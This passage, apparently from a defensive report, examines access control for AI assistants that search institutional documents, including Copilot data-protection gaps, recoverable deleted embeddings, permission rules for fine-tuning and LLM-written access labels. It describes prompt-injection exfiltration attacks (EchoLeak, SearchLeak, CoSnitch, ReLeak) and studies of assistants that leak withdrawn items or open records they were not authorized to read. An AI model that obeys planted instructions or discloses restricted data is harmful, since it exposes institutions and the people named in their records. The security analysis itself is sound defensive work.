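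Microsoft has partly conceded this by offering two controls that restore some of the obscurity. Administrators can temporarily limit Copilot's search to a list of chosen sites, or flag a site so that users can't find it through Copilot or company-wide search. Neither control changes who can open a file, so anyone who already has the address of an overshared file can still read it. For a trial, Microsoft suggests giving a subset of users access to no more than 100 popular, low-risk sites.

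These measures are a stopgap until the organisation corrects the access lists by removing people who shouldn't be on them. Software can report that 3,000 employees may open a spreadsheet, but it usually can't determine whether they should, because a canteen menu and a redundancy plan can have exactly the same list. Someone who knows the documents has to decide, and a large organisation may need thousands of these decisions from people with other work to do.

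### Files that a person may read and an assistant may not

Some institutions want a second rule, beyond the access list, that keeps certain documents out of the assistant even when the user is allowed to read them. For example, a police force may want to keep the text of a redundancy plan out of Copilot, even for the chief constable who is drafting it, because a summary may not carry the plan's label. She could paste the summary into a briefing without thinking, and a copy may stay in her chat history.

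With *P*(*u*, *d*) as the permission check for user *u* and document *d*, and *R*(*d*) as the rule on AI processing, the assistant may use a document only if

*P*(*u*, *d*) = permit and *R*(*d*) = allow

A failure of *P* lets someone read a document they had no right to read. If *R* fails, the reader is entitled to the text, but it goes somewhere the institution wanted to keep it out of. *R* can't correct an error in *P*. A contractor who was given access to the plant's security plan by mistake can still open it directly after an administrator has blocked the assistant from reading it.

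Microsoft implements the second rule through data loss prevention (DLP), software that recognises sensitive material and restricts what people or programs can do with it. An administrator can write a DLP rule that makes Copilot leave out anything labelled "Confidential". Before that option existed, administrators relied on the labels alone. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) explained that a label could stop Copilot from using a protected file's content, but not from finding the file by searching its metadata.

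The DLP rule also has gaps. It doesn't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025 or any calendar invitations. The software can't scan files that users upload with their questions. A blocked document may still appear in an answer's citations, where its title can reveal information. At first the rule worked only for files in two of Microsoft's cloud stores, but Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity-labeled files* (2026) that from mid-April it would cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever users keep them.

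On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled "Confidential" despite data loss prevention policies that should have prevented it. In an advisory of 3 February, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the fault, tracked as CW1226324, to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that sent messages presumably include earlier messages from their threads, so Copilot may have read some incoming mail as well.

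Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how long the fault lasted. TechRadar reported that a fix began rolling out in early February, while CPO Magazine warned that confidential emails from before 20 February might have been affected. Those dates would put the end of the fault between two weeks and a month after the first reports. The start date is unclear, but Copilot Chat had been reaching business customers since September 2025, so the fault may have begun months before the first complaint.

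ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is believable, because the users had written the emails themselves. In the terms above, *P* held and *R* failed. Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". This is harder to accept, because the administrators' settings were still there but the software wasn't applying them to two folders.

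The DLP rule is ordinary software that runs outside the model, the same kind of control that cut leaks to zero in the retrieval experiments. A bug in such a control can leave a whole folder open until somebody notices, rather than causing occasional lapses as a model might. In this case, the customers noticed the problem first.

### Copies that keep the old permissions

A permission record can also be right at its source but wrong in the index, because early filtering commonly relies on group labels that the indexing software copied there earlier. If the software refreshes those labels once every 24 hours, a detective who leaves an abuse inquiry at a random moment can still question the assistant about the victims for another 12 hours on average, and for up to 24. Changes to Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) rules can also take up to four hours to reach Copilot. When permissions change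 on a folder of 3,000 files with 20 chunks each, the software has to relabel 60,000 chunks, and a job that crashes halfway leaves half of them with the old labels.

One remedy is to filter first by the permission labels copied into the index, then check the remaining chunks, perhaps ten, against the live permission record. The second check blocks users who have just lost access. It doesn't help an officer who joined an inquiry this morning if the new permission hasn't reached the index, but that error withholds a document rather than disclosing one.

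Users also create copies when they attach documents to an assistant. Kent Police (2026) published a Copilot procedure in January under which all staff get Copilot Chat, which can read only the public web and documents the user attaches. Each time someone attaches a document, the system saves a copy in their personal OneDrive cloud storage, in a folder called "Microsoft Copilot Chat Files". The OneDrive retention schedule determines how long the copy stays there.

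The procedure allows officers to use Copilot to build briefing timelines from witness statements and to look for lines of enquiry in evidence and intelligence, so many of the copies will be sensitive. For example, an officer might attach twelve statements from a case folder and leave the case a month later. When an administrator removes the officer from the folder, the twelve copies stay in the officer's own storage, where the officer still has permission to read them.

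Some Kent staff have a full Copilot licence, which can search any emails, Teams messages, and SharePoint and OneDrive libraries that the user already has permission to see. An investigator with this licence can therefore search the forgotten copies and years of shared folders if the permissions allow it, which the forces' own account of their project left vague. Kent has not connected either version of Copilot to Athena, the Police National Computer or its other policing systems, so Copilot cannot search much of the most sensitive material.

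#### Deleted documents

Deleting a document doesn't necessarily remove it from the index. Many vector databases link similar embeddings in a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. Removing an embedding would break the links that run through it, so the database commonly marks it as deleted and hides it from results but leaves it on disk.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems and deleted 500. They recovered all 500 deleted embeddings from ChromaDB almost unchanged. The index they used in FAISS has no working delete function. They inferred that Weaviate still held the deleted embeddings because its files grew slightly after the deletions, but they couldn't read its storage format to confirm this.

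Software can turn an embedding back into approximate text. Vec2Text, the tool in this study, guesses a passage, compares the guess's embedding with the target and revises the guess to bring the two closer. On 98 biographical entries about living people, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. On 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It also got 73.4% of patients' genders right, compared with about half expected by chance.

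Real medical notes were much harder to recover than Wikipedia passages. The researchers measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with 1 for a perfect match. Wikipedia passages scored 0.207, and 100 real intensive-care notes scored about 0.005. After further training on medical text and a change to how the tool searched for wording, the score rose to 0.232 on notes set aside for testing. Liu and colleagues caution that when the original attack barely works, a low score after adding a defence doesn't show that the defence is strong.

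The attacker also needs the raw index files. A database administrator, someone who steals a backup or someone who finds a badly configured cloud store might have them, but an employee typing questions into the assistant would not. For most institutions this is a smaller risk than oversharing. It matters most where the law requires deletion, because a police force could truthfully report that a search returns nothing about a person while the person's name can still be recovered from the disk.

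Rebuilding the index removes deleted embeddings from the current copy but not from last month's backup. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings at deletion and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and cut recovery to zero. The method fails if the key survives, and they found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key readable. If the database stored the embeddings unencrypted while they were in use, a backup from that period would also defeat the method. An institution that promises deletion therefore has to delete index backups on the same schedule as the documents.

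#### The index as a target

Someone who breaks into the index directly may bypass the document permissions. On 28 February 2026 the security startup CodeWall used an automated hacking agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that the agent had "full read and write access to the entire production database" within two hours. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists what CodeWall said the agent could access, including 3.68 million document chunks, 46.5 million chat messages and 95 sets of standing instructions that controlled how Lilli answered.

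McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The two accounts are partly compatible, because CodeWall's totals may describe what the agent could have read, while McKinsey's statement concerns the data actually accessed. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, found the flaw credible and the claimed scope "not fully evidenced", which seems fair. If CodeWall is right about how much the agent could read, one flaw exposed the text of documents that McKinsey may have protected carefully in their original folders.

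### Models trained on restricted files

An institution can also fine-tune a model by training it further on the institution's own documents so that it picks up their vocabulary and style. The documents' contents then influence the model's internal numbers, so a filter has no separate chunk of text to remove. If the training set included the salary policy, a user might get its substance from an answer that draws on no retrieved document.

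In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual defences are inadequate here. An output filter can search for card numbers, but it can't determine whether a sentence comes from a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any single training example can affect a model, protects one record at a time. A confidential reorganisation may be discussed in hundreds of emails, and protecting them all together would require adding so much noise that the model would be of little use.

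They propose a strict rule instead. If *D*ₘ is the set of sensitive documents used to fine-tune model *m*, and *A*(*u*) is the set that user *u* may read, then

users(*m*) = { *u* : *D*ₘ ⊆ *A*(*u*) }

A person may use the model only if they are cleared for every document in its training set. Sibo Liu's rule for mixed summaries has the same form.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees and 1,000 documents. Everyone may read 600 of the documents, 200 engineers may read another 300, and ten of those engineers may read the last 100, which concern security. A model for everyone can learn from 600 documents, and a model for all the engineers can learn from 900. Only ten people could use a model trained on all 1,000.

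If an administrator names the group that will use the model, the software gathers the documents that everyone in the group may read. If no group is named, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination of users and documents with the most user–document pairs. In this example, the all-staff model has 600,000 pairs, the engineers' model 180,000 and the ten-person model 10,000. The method would therefore choose the all-staff model, even though it would be trained on nothing that only engineers may read. Finding the best combination exactly is impractical for a large organisation. A shortcut takes each access list already in use, finds the documents that everyone on it may read, and then adds anyone else who may read them all. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

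The rule works only if the permission lists are correct. If the salary spreadsheet is mistakenly open to "All staff", the rule allows the all-staff model to be trained on it, and correcting the permissions later doesn't remove what the model has learned. Applied strictly, the rule would then require the company either to withdraw the model from everyone who had lost access to the file or to retrain it without the file. With retrieval, the correction takes effect when the index is next refreshed.

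### A battlefield system with no limits by user

Sometimes a system has no working permission records. One example was the prototype of NGC2 (Next Generation Command and Control), a platform that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building to share battlefield data. In a September 2025 memo, Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that any authorised user could reach all its applications and data regardless of clearance or operational need, and that users' actions were not logged. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli added, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

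Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, didn't dispute the findings and described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security problems. Poor access control is understandable in an early prototype, but NGC2 went on to exercises with real units. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Army had picked Anduril to lead the system's shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion.

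Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that officials have since described better security checks: continuous scanning of new software, risk assessments for every application, and cyber defence assessments alongside the tests. These checks address the memo's complaint about insecure code, but they don't establish that a logistics clerk can no longer open an intelligence report, which would require a record of who needs access to what.

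NGC2 is a data platform rather than a document-grounded assistant, but an assistant built on such a platform would have no access restrictions to filter results by. Even if its search followed users' permissions perfectly, every user could retrieve everything.

### Can a model write the missing labels?

Writing permission records by hand takes a long time. A language model could instead read and label each document once, in advance, and ordinary software would then enforce the labels. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with the records of an imaginary clinic.

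The researchers wrote labels for 105 documents. Each label had a sensitivity tier, such as "financial" or "clinical", and an access list of permitted roles. The researchers also invented 24 people to request the documents, including patients, doctors, nurses, billing specialists, HR managers and IT contractors. Each person requested every document, which made 2,520 requests, or "flows".

A program called a gate approved or denied each request. It checked that the person's role was on the document's list and valid in that setting. For documents about an individual, it also required a recorded assignment to that individual, so doctors could open only their own patients' charts. The gate had no access to the wording of the request. With the researchers' labels, it permitted 259 flows and denied 2,261, all as intended.

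They then had language models write the labels from each document's title, type, subject and full text, and from general guidance on which roles need which kinds of record. The gate and the assignments stayed the same. They tried seven configurations of six models and repeated the labelling five times with each configuration.

| Model | Tier correct | Access list correct | Forbidden flows permitted | Legitimate flows refused | Decisions that changed over five labellings |
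|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, extended thinking off | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models got 78–86% of the tiers right but reproduced as few as 23% of the access lists. By restoring the original labels one field at a time, the researchers traced every wrongful disclosure to the access list. A reader can tell from a document's text that it is a billing record, but not whether this clinic lets nurses see billing records, because the clinic decides that.

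Most of the 2,520 flows were easy denials, which makes the error counts look small. In 1,620 of them, the person was asking from a part of the clinic unrelated to the document. GPT-5.4's labels blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate flows (39%), and even the best configuration blocked 10%. There might also have been more wrongful disclosures without the hand-written assignments. If a model wrongly added "Nurse" to a patient's psychiatric notes, only nurses assigned to that patient could open them. An archive that lacks access lists probably lacks assignments too.

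Across five labellings of the same documents with the same instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Opus 4.8 permitted 34 to 57 forbidden flows, depending on which labelling the clinic kept. A majority vote over the five permitted 33 for Opus, barely fewer than its best single labelling, and 66 for Sonnet 5, more than any of its single labellings. The Anthropic models ran with their default randomness and the OpenAI models ran with it turned down where possible, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two companies.

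In a separate test, the researchers removed the gate and asked the models to judge 214 flows drawn from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. GPT-5.4-mini did best, agreeing with the court-based answer on 87.8% of the flows. But only 20 of the flows were prohibited, and GPT-5.4-mini permitted 11 of those. A model that permitted all 20 and got everything else right would have scored 90.7%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety here.

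One researcher's labels served as the correct answers for the clinic, and another specialist might have disagreed with some of them. That weakens the accuracy figures but not the finding that individual models gave inconsistent answers. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a more capable model still can't recover an access list from a document that doesn't contain it. Their results fit this, since GPT-5.4 did worse on the lists than its two smaller versions. The study didn't test a model that could also consult the staff directory, the clinic's written policies and the lists on similar files, as a human administrator would. Such a model might do considerably better, though it would repeat any oversharing in the lists it learned from.

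The researchers suggest having a model draft the descriptive labels and an accountable person approve the access lists, but they have not yet tested this. It may help with oversharing, because every configuration got the tier right on all or nearly all of the employment records. Most of the mistakes concerned records that mixed clinical and financial material. A model could therefore search an archive for files that look like personnel records, and ordinary software could pick out the ones that "All staff" may open. The salary spreadsheet would be on that list, and someone in personnel would still have to decide which six managers need it.

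## Hidden instructions in documents, and answers that reach other people

Suppose the personnel office corrects the salary spreadsheet's access list so that only the six managers can open it. An outsider might still get figures from it through one of those managers, because the permission check applies to the manager, who is entitled to the file.

### How an outsider uses an employee's access

The attack starts when someone posing as a supplier sends the manager an email that includes text intended for the assistant. The indexing software adds the email to the manager's searchable mail like any other message. A few days later the manager asks the assistant about that supplier, and the search adds the email's text to the context alongside the question. The model treats part of the email as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, and searches for salaries. The filter passes the results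 because the search runs with the manager's permissions. The figures then leave the institution, either in a reply that the manager sends or in a web request that the software makes by itself.

The model can make this mistake because it receives the question and the retrieved chunks as one run of text. It also can't tell from a request's content alone whether the request is genuine. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a request for a project's revenue reads the same whether it comes from the employee's boss or from an attacker. An email assistant is supposed to help with the boss's request, so it can't ignore every request it finds in an email. Whether it should help depends on who sent the request, and like Hardy's compiler, it acts with authority that the sender lacks.

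Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes three conditions that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Assistants for internal records meet the first condition by design, and most meet the second because outsiders write much of what institutions file. A police force keeps emails from suspects, a power plant keeps suppliers' manuals, and a drug regulator keeps applications from the companies it regulates.

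An attacker also needs a way to get the data out. PG&E runs Neutron without cloud access, which helps because software that can't reach the internet can't send a stolen file to an attacker's server. But an employee could still paste an answer into an email.

### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that Microsoft's Copilot assistants met all three conditions. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported a flaw it named EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could have used it to take information from a user's connected Microsoft 365 services without the user clicking on anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, Information Security Buzz reported, and published an advisory in June. The advisory rated the flaw critical,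 according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

The SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot required a user to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, lists emails, login codes, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive among the data an attacker could reach in its report *SearchLeak* (2026). The attacker's instruction was in the link, so screening the archive for suspicious documents would have missed it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, describes the flaw as already fully mitigated and lists it as not exploited.

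Varonis also found CoSnitch, which affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to UNU, it did not affect the business version. It still matters to institutions because an employee may connect a work account to a personal assistant. One click on a link could expose the user's past chats and whatever they had connected, which might include Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and a calendar. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), an attacker could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would survive a change of password.

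Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and the fix came on 18 August 2026. Microsoft reports no exploitation. Its advisory credits three people, including a Microsoft employee, with finding the flaw. If they found it independently, an attacker could plausibly have found it too.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, each starting with an email. Reports call these attacks "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email, but the victim did have to ask Copilot for something. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) explains that an ordinary request led Copilot to search the mailbox. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the dates of the three fixes and reports that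 Cato AI Labs, where the researchers work, knows of no real attacks.

| Flaw | Data within reach | What the user had to do | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Connected Microsoft 365 services | No click needed | May 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | Emails, login codes, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Click a link | By 4 June 2026 | None |
| CoSnitch | Accounts connected to the consumer Copilot, past chats, memory | Click a link | 18 August 2026 | None |
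| ReLeak | Work emails, chats and files | Make an ordinary Copilot request | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None |

The last column is only partly reassuring. Varonis says the traffic CoSnitch produced looked like Copilot's normal activity, so a victim's security team would have had little to notice. Microsoft runs the service and is better placed to look, but it doesn't explain in its SearchLeak and CoSnitch advisories what it checked before answering "No". Varonis and Cato sell security products and gain from alarming people, but Microsoft fixed everything they reported, so the flaws are not in doubt.

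Cato's researchers, who include the team that found EchoLeak, said that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft closed each attack route after researchers reported it, but an outsider's email could still steer the assistant a year and a half after the EchoLeak fix. This suggests that Microsoft had been fixing individual routes without solving the general problem.

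Varonis notes that in the business version, the attacker gets the victim's access. Oversharing therefore makes these attacks easier. An attacker who wants the salary spreadsheet has to trick one of six managers if only they can open it, but can trick any of 3,000 people if it is open to "All staff".

### Checking everyone who will receive the answer

Bhatt and colleagues, whose rule for fine-tuned models appeared earlier, propose a similar rule for retrieval. Before any document enters the context, the software checks that everyone who will receive the answer may read it. If user *u* is writing to recipients *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the assistant may use only the documents in

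*A*(*u*) ∩ *A*(*r*₁) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*r*ₙ)

This is Sibo Liu's rule for summaries in reverse, since it starts from the readers and works out which sources the assistant may use.

The engineer with the slow valve might ask the assistant to draft a reply to a colleague at the plant and to the outside contractor who will repair the valve. The engineer is allowed to read all ten of the closest chunks, but the colleague and the contractor are not.

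| Source | Chunks | Colleague may read | Contractor may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve manual, in a folder shared for the job | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Old work orders | 5 | Yes | No |
| Incident report | 1 | Yes | No |
| Contract price schedule | 1 | No | No |

The assistant could use nine chunks if the engineer were writing only to the colleague, but it can use only three with the contractor copied in. If the software filters before ranking, it will fill the other seven places with less relevant text from the shared folder. If the contractor has no account on the plant's systems, the software has no record of what the contractor may read, so the safe assumption is that the contractor may read nothing internal. The assistant would then have to write the reply without the archive.

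In return, the contractor can't obtain the price schedule by hiding a request for it in an email, because the schedule never reaches the model.

This is a serious drawback, though, because people usually write to each other to pass on something the other person can't look up. The contractor needs to know that the valve has stuck before, and the engineer is probably entitled to explain that. An access-control list records only who may open the work orders, not what an engineer may tell a contractor about them.

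Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception for this. If the user will review the draft before sending it, the software can ask for consent to use a document that one of the recipients isn't allowed to read. If the assistant sends messages without review, it must leave the document out. The engineer might see a list of the five work orders, the incident report and the price schedule, and approve everything except the price schedule.

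Asking the engineer for permission before opening a confidential file is a better safeguard than asking them to check the finished email. In the scenario that Bhatt and colleagues describe, an attacker's hidden request makes the assistant put a confidential figure into the draft in disguised form. The user reads a polite, sensible reply and sends it. A request for permission to open the price schedule would be much harder to miss, at least the first few times. Someone who sees thirty such requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

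How often that would happen is unknown. Bhatt and colleagues argue from worked scenarios and don't measure how many useful documents the rule would exclude or how carefully people would answer the consent requests. The Microsoft product that uses their work applies only the rule for fine-tuning.

#### Attackers who are not recipients

A check on recipients also might not stop EchoLeak or ReLeak. When an employee asks Copilot a question for private use, the employee is the only intended recipient, so every document the employee is allowed to read passes the check. The data then leaves by a route that nobody listed as a recipient.

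Bhatt and colleagues say the rule should cover every participant, meaning any user involved in the interaction. That could include whoever wrote an email that the assistant retrieves, although their examples concern people who will read the output. If email writers count as participants, the rule would stop an outsider's email from pulling in internal files. But it would also stop a purchasing officer from asking whether a supplier's quote fits the budget, because the supplier wrote the quote and isn't allowed to read the budget.

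After EchoLeak, Aim Labs' researchers favoured this kind of separation, arguing in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Microsoft offers customers a cruder option, a data loss prevention setting that can keep external emails out of Copilot. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes the setting and warns that it makes Copilot less useful. With it on, the purchasing officer would have to compare the two documents by hand, as before.

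### Screening, filtering and isolation

Most existing defences instead let the outsider's text in and try to stop it from doing harm. Bhatt and colleagues object that these defences work only some of the time.

Before the model reads the text, input screening software can remove passages that look like instructions, or label each passage with its origin so that the model can tell the user's words from someone else's. Developers can also train the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text. These measures reduce usefulness only slightly, but Bhatt and colleagues report that tests with the BIPIA benchmark revealed weaknesses across different kinds of attack and model.

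Even a good screen has trouble with an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose it catches 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 emails gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who discovers what the screen misses can send more of the same, and a defender who spots the campaign can block it. A correct permission check returns the same result however many times someone tries.

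Output filtering checks the answer before it goes out. Like the guard that deleted matching runs of tokens, it can miss a disguised fact, and it usually lacks information about what the recipient is allowed to read. Varonis advises developers to clean an answer as the software displays it, because a filter that waits for the complete answer may run after the data has leaked.

A third approach isolates the untrusted text. A design called CaMeL builds a plan from the user's request, then freezes the plan so that retrieved text can't add steps. An email then couldn't make the assistant contact an outside server unless the user's request called for it. This should help against attacks like EchoLeak.

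Bhatt and colleagues reply that the attack in their scenario would still succeed. The user has asked the assistant to look things up and answer the attacker's email, so the frozen plan already includes a search and a reply. CaMeL also enforces policies on what may happen to data, but they argue that an attacker could defeat these by disguising the secret. This second argument is less convincing, because a policy that tracks which documents an answer came from doesn't depend on the answer's wording. Their own recipient check avoids the problem for much the same reason.

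Fixed rules in software can fail here too. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the protections ReLeak defeated included a documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, the closed environment where Copilot runs code. The recipient check addresses the main danger when an assistant writes to outsiders, but closing the routes by which data can leave matters more if it only answers the person asking. Input screening is worth adding in both cases, since it stops some attacks and inconveniences few people.

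### Drafts that several people can edit

Shared documents create the same problem without anyone sending an email. Suppose the engineer and the contractor are writing a repair plan together, and the contractor hides an instruction in the draft. When the engineer later asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it may search the engineer's files for supporting detail and put some of it into the text, where the contractor can read it.

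This can happen even if the contractor isn't malicious. An assistant asked to make a paragraph more specific may add a figure from the price schedule because it is relevant. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the software check the permissions of everyone who can read the draft before it retrieves anything for the engineer.

The readers of a draft can also change. If the engineer adds a second contractor to the document in March, that contractor can read text the assistant wrote in January from files that were checked only against the people who could read the draft then. The software could record the sources behind each passage and check them again whenever someone joins. A draft open to "All staff" would limit the assistant to sources that all 3,000 employees may read.

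### Deletions that leave a trace

An author who notices a sensitive detail in a draft will usually ask the assistant to remove it. The assistant may do so and then mention what it removed. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) calls such a statement a revision trace.

In one real conversation, a user who wanted to share some code asked an assistant to remove a password from it first. The assistant deleted the password from the code, then repeated it in a comment describing the change.

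Zhang and colleagues looked for such traces in three public collections of conversations with AI assistants. Of 26,753 requests to revise something, 2,363 (8.8%) produced a reply that described the edit. Requests to withdraw something were much more likely to leave a trace than other changes. In the largest collection, 36.8% of withdrawals did so, compared with 5.4% of replacements. Many traces were harmless, such as a remark that the assistant had removed some button settings from a web page.

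To measure how much the traces reveal, the researchers wrote 100 tasks in which a user drafts a message, report or piece of code for someone else, and asks for an item and then withdraws it along the way. They gave the tasks to six models, both as a conversation and with the material in files that an agent could search. The final reply described the edit in 56.9% of the conversations and 50.3% of the agent runs. A reader who saw only that reply could identify the withdrawn item in 13.7% and 13.4% of cases, respectively.

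Another test supports the view that the traces caused most of these leaks. The reader could recover the item from 303 of 1,239 replies. Deleting the sentence that described the edit reduced that number to 24, while deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length reduced it only to 293.

The reader recovered 18.7% of the personal information but none of the passwords or other credentials. Only six of the 200 items were credentials, so this is weak evidence that passwords are safe. For a police force, the figure for personal information is the worrying one. A detective might ask the assistant to remove a witness's name from a briefing for another agency, then send the briefing with a note underneath that names the witness.

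Most traces appeared in the remarks before or after the document. The researchers' software found traces within the document in 4.6% of conversations and 13.8% of agent runs, and human checkers confirmed them in 3.6% and 7.6%. Copying only the document into an email therefore avoids most traces. Telling the model that the whole reply would go to the recipient worked less well, as 36.4% of replies still contained a trace.

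Telling the assistant from the start to leave an item out doesn't fully work either. In a matched comparison, 64.6% of replies contained a trace of the item when the user withdrew it partway through, and 35.6% did when the first message said to leave it out. The researchers also built a filter that removes traces from the finished reply, and report that it sharply reduced recovery of the item with little loss of the content the recipient needed. A recipient check at retrieval would prevent some of these cases earlier, by keeping the witness's name out of the draft. If the detective typed the name into the conversation, the software would also have to apply that check to everything already in the context.

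## Relying on the model to withhold information

Once a witness's name is in the model's context, restricting which documents it retrieves can't keep the name out of the briefing. The detective has to rely on the model to leave the name out, or on a later check of the answer. Institutions arrange this in four ways, which differ in what information is available when deciding whether to withhold the name.

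| Mechanism | When it acts | Information available | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | While the model searches, reads and writes | The conversation, the retrieved text and general habits from training | The institution's own permission records |
| Instructions in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of every context | While the model searches, reads and writes | The same, plus any rules and user details the institution includes | Anything nobody thought to include |
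| A second model that judges requests or documents | Before the main model acts or reads | One request or document, and a description of the user's role | The rest of the conversation |
| A filter on the finished answer | After the model has written | The answer, and sometimes the protected sources | Who may know a fact that the answer has rephrased |

Suppose the engineer asks whether the slow valve has stuck before, and one of the ten chunks comes from the security plan. A judge that reads only the question will approve the question, because nothing in its wording suggests a security plan. The main model has the chunk and may recognise what it is, but it can't tell whether this engineer may read it unless the system prompt lists the engineer's permissions. An output filter might receive a sentence saying that guards check the valve twice a night, with no indication of which file it came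 from.

Developers train models to refuse by giving them many examples of requests to decline. This training may not carry over from conversation to tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), five models all refused a chat request to bypass the normal procedure by pulling a student's full academic history and emailing it to a personal address. In another trial, a user demanded only structured output from a model that had a tool for looking up student records. The model wrote that no authorization note was required, then requested the private record twice. This failure matters for archive assistants because they open files through tool calls, though one transcript can't show how common it is.

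*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes training models to reason about permission, which ordinary training does not teach them to do. Information and users both carry permission labels, and the model works out whether the user has access before it responds. But someone still has to write the labels, and once they exist, ordinary software can compare them too.

Telling a model to keep secrets seems to achieve little. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models a system prompt that forbade them to reveal raw database content or facts available only from the database. An attacker then asked up to seven questions about each of 80 protected items. With Qwen3-8B, having the source document in the context raised the share of hidden facts recovered by 43.3 percentage points without the instruction and 45.8 points with it. None of the four models clearly improved with the instruction. Larger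 models usually follow instructions better, so they might withhold information better.

### Refusing after reading

An assistant that has read a misconduct file might give a clerk the same refusal as one that never opened it. But the file's text is now in the first assistant's context, where a follow-up question or an instruction hidden in another document may lead the assistant to reveal it. As with late filtering, copies may also remain in logs or with an outside host.

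The benchmark *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, November 2026) measures how often agents read records before confirming that they are allowed to. Each of its 100 tasks has two versions. The request, tools and company rules are the same in both (except in two older tasks, where the wording differs), but one stored fact makes the request authorized in one version and unauthorized in the other. An agent passes a task only if it completes the work in the authorized version and does no harm in either. Agents that always refuse or always obey score zero.

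For example, a user might ask an accounts agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. An agent that reads the policy first finds that verification failed and stops. If the agent instead requests the policy and the bank record together, it still refuses to pay when it discovers the failed verification, but it has already read a record it wasn't allowed to open.

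Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations. GPT 6.2 Astra scored highest, passing 59.8% of the pairs, but was statistically tied with Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows results for five of the configurations, in per cent.

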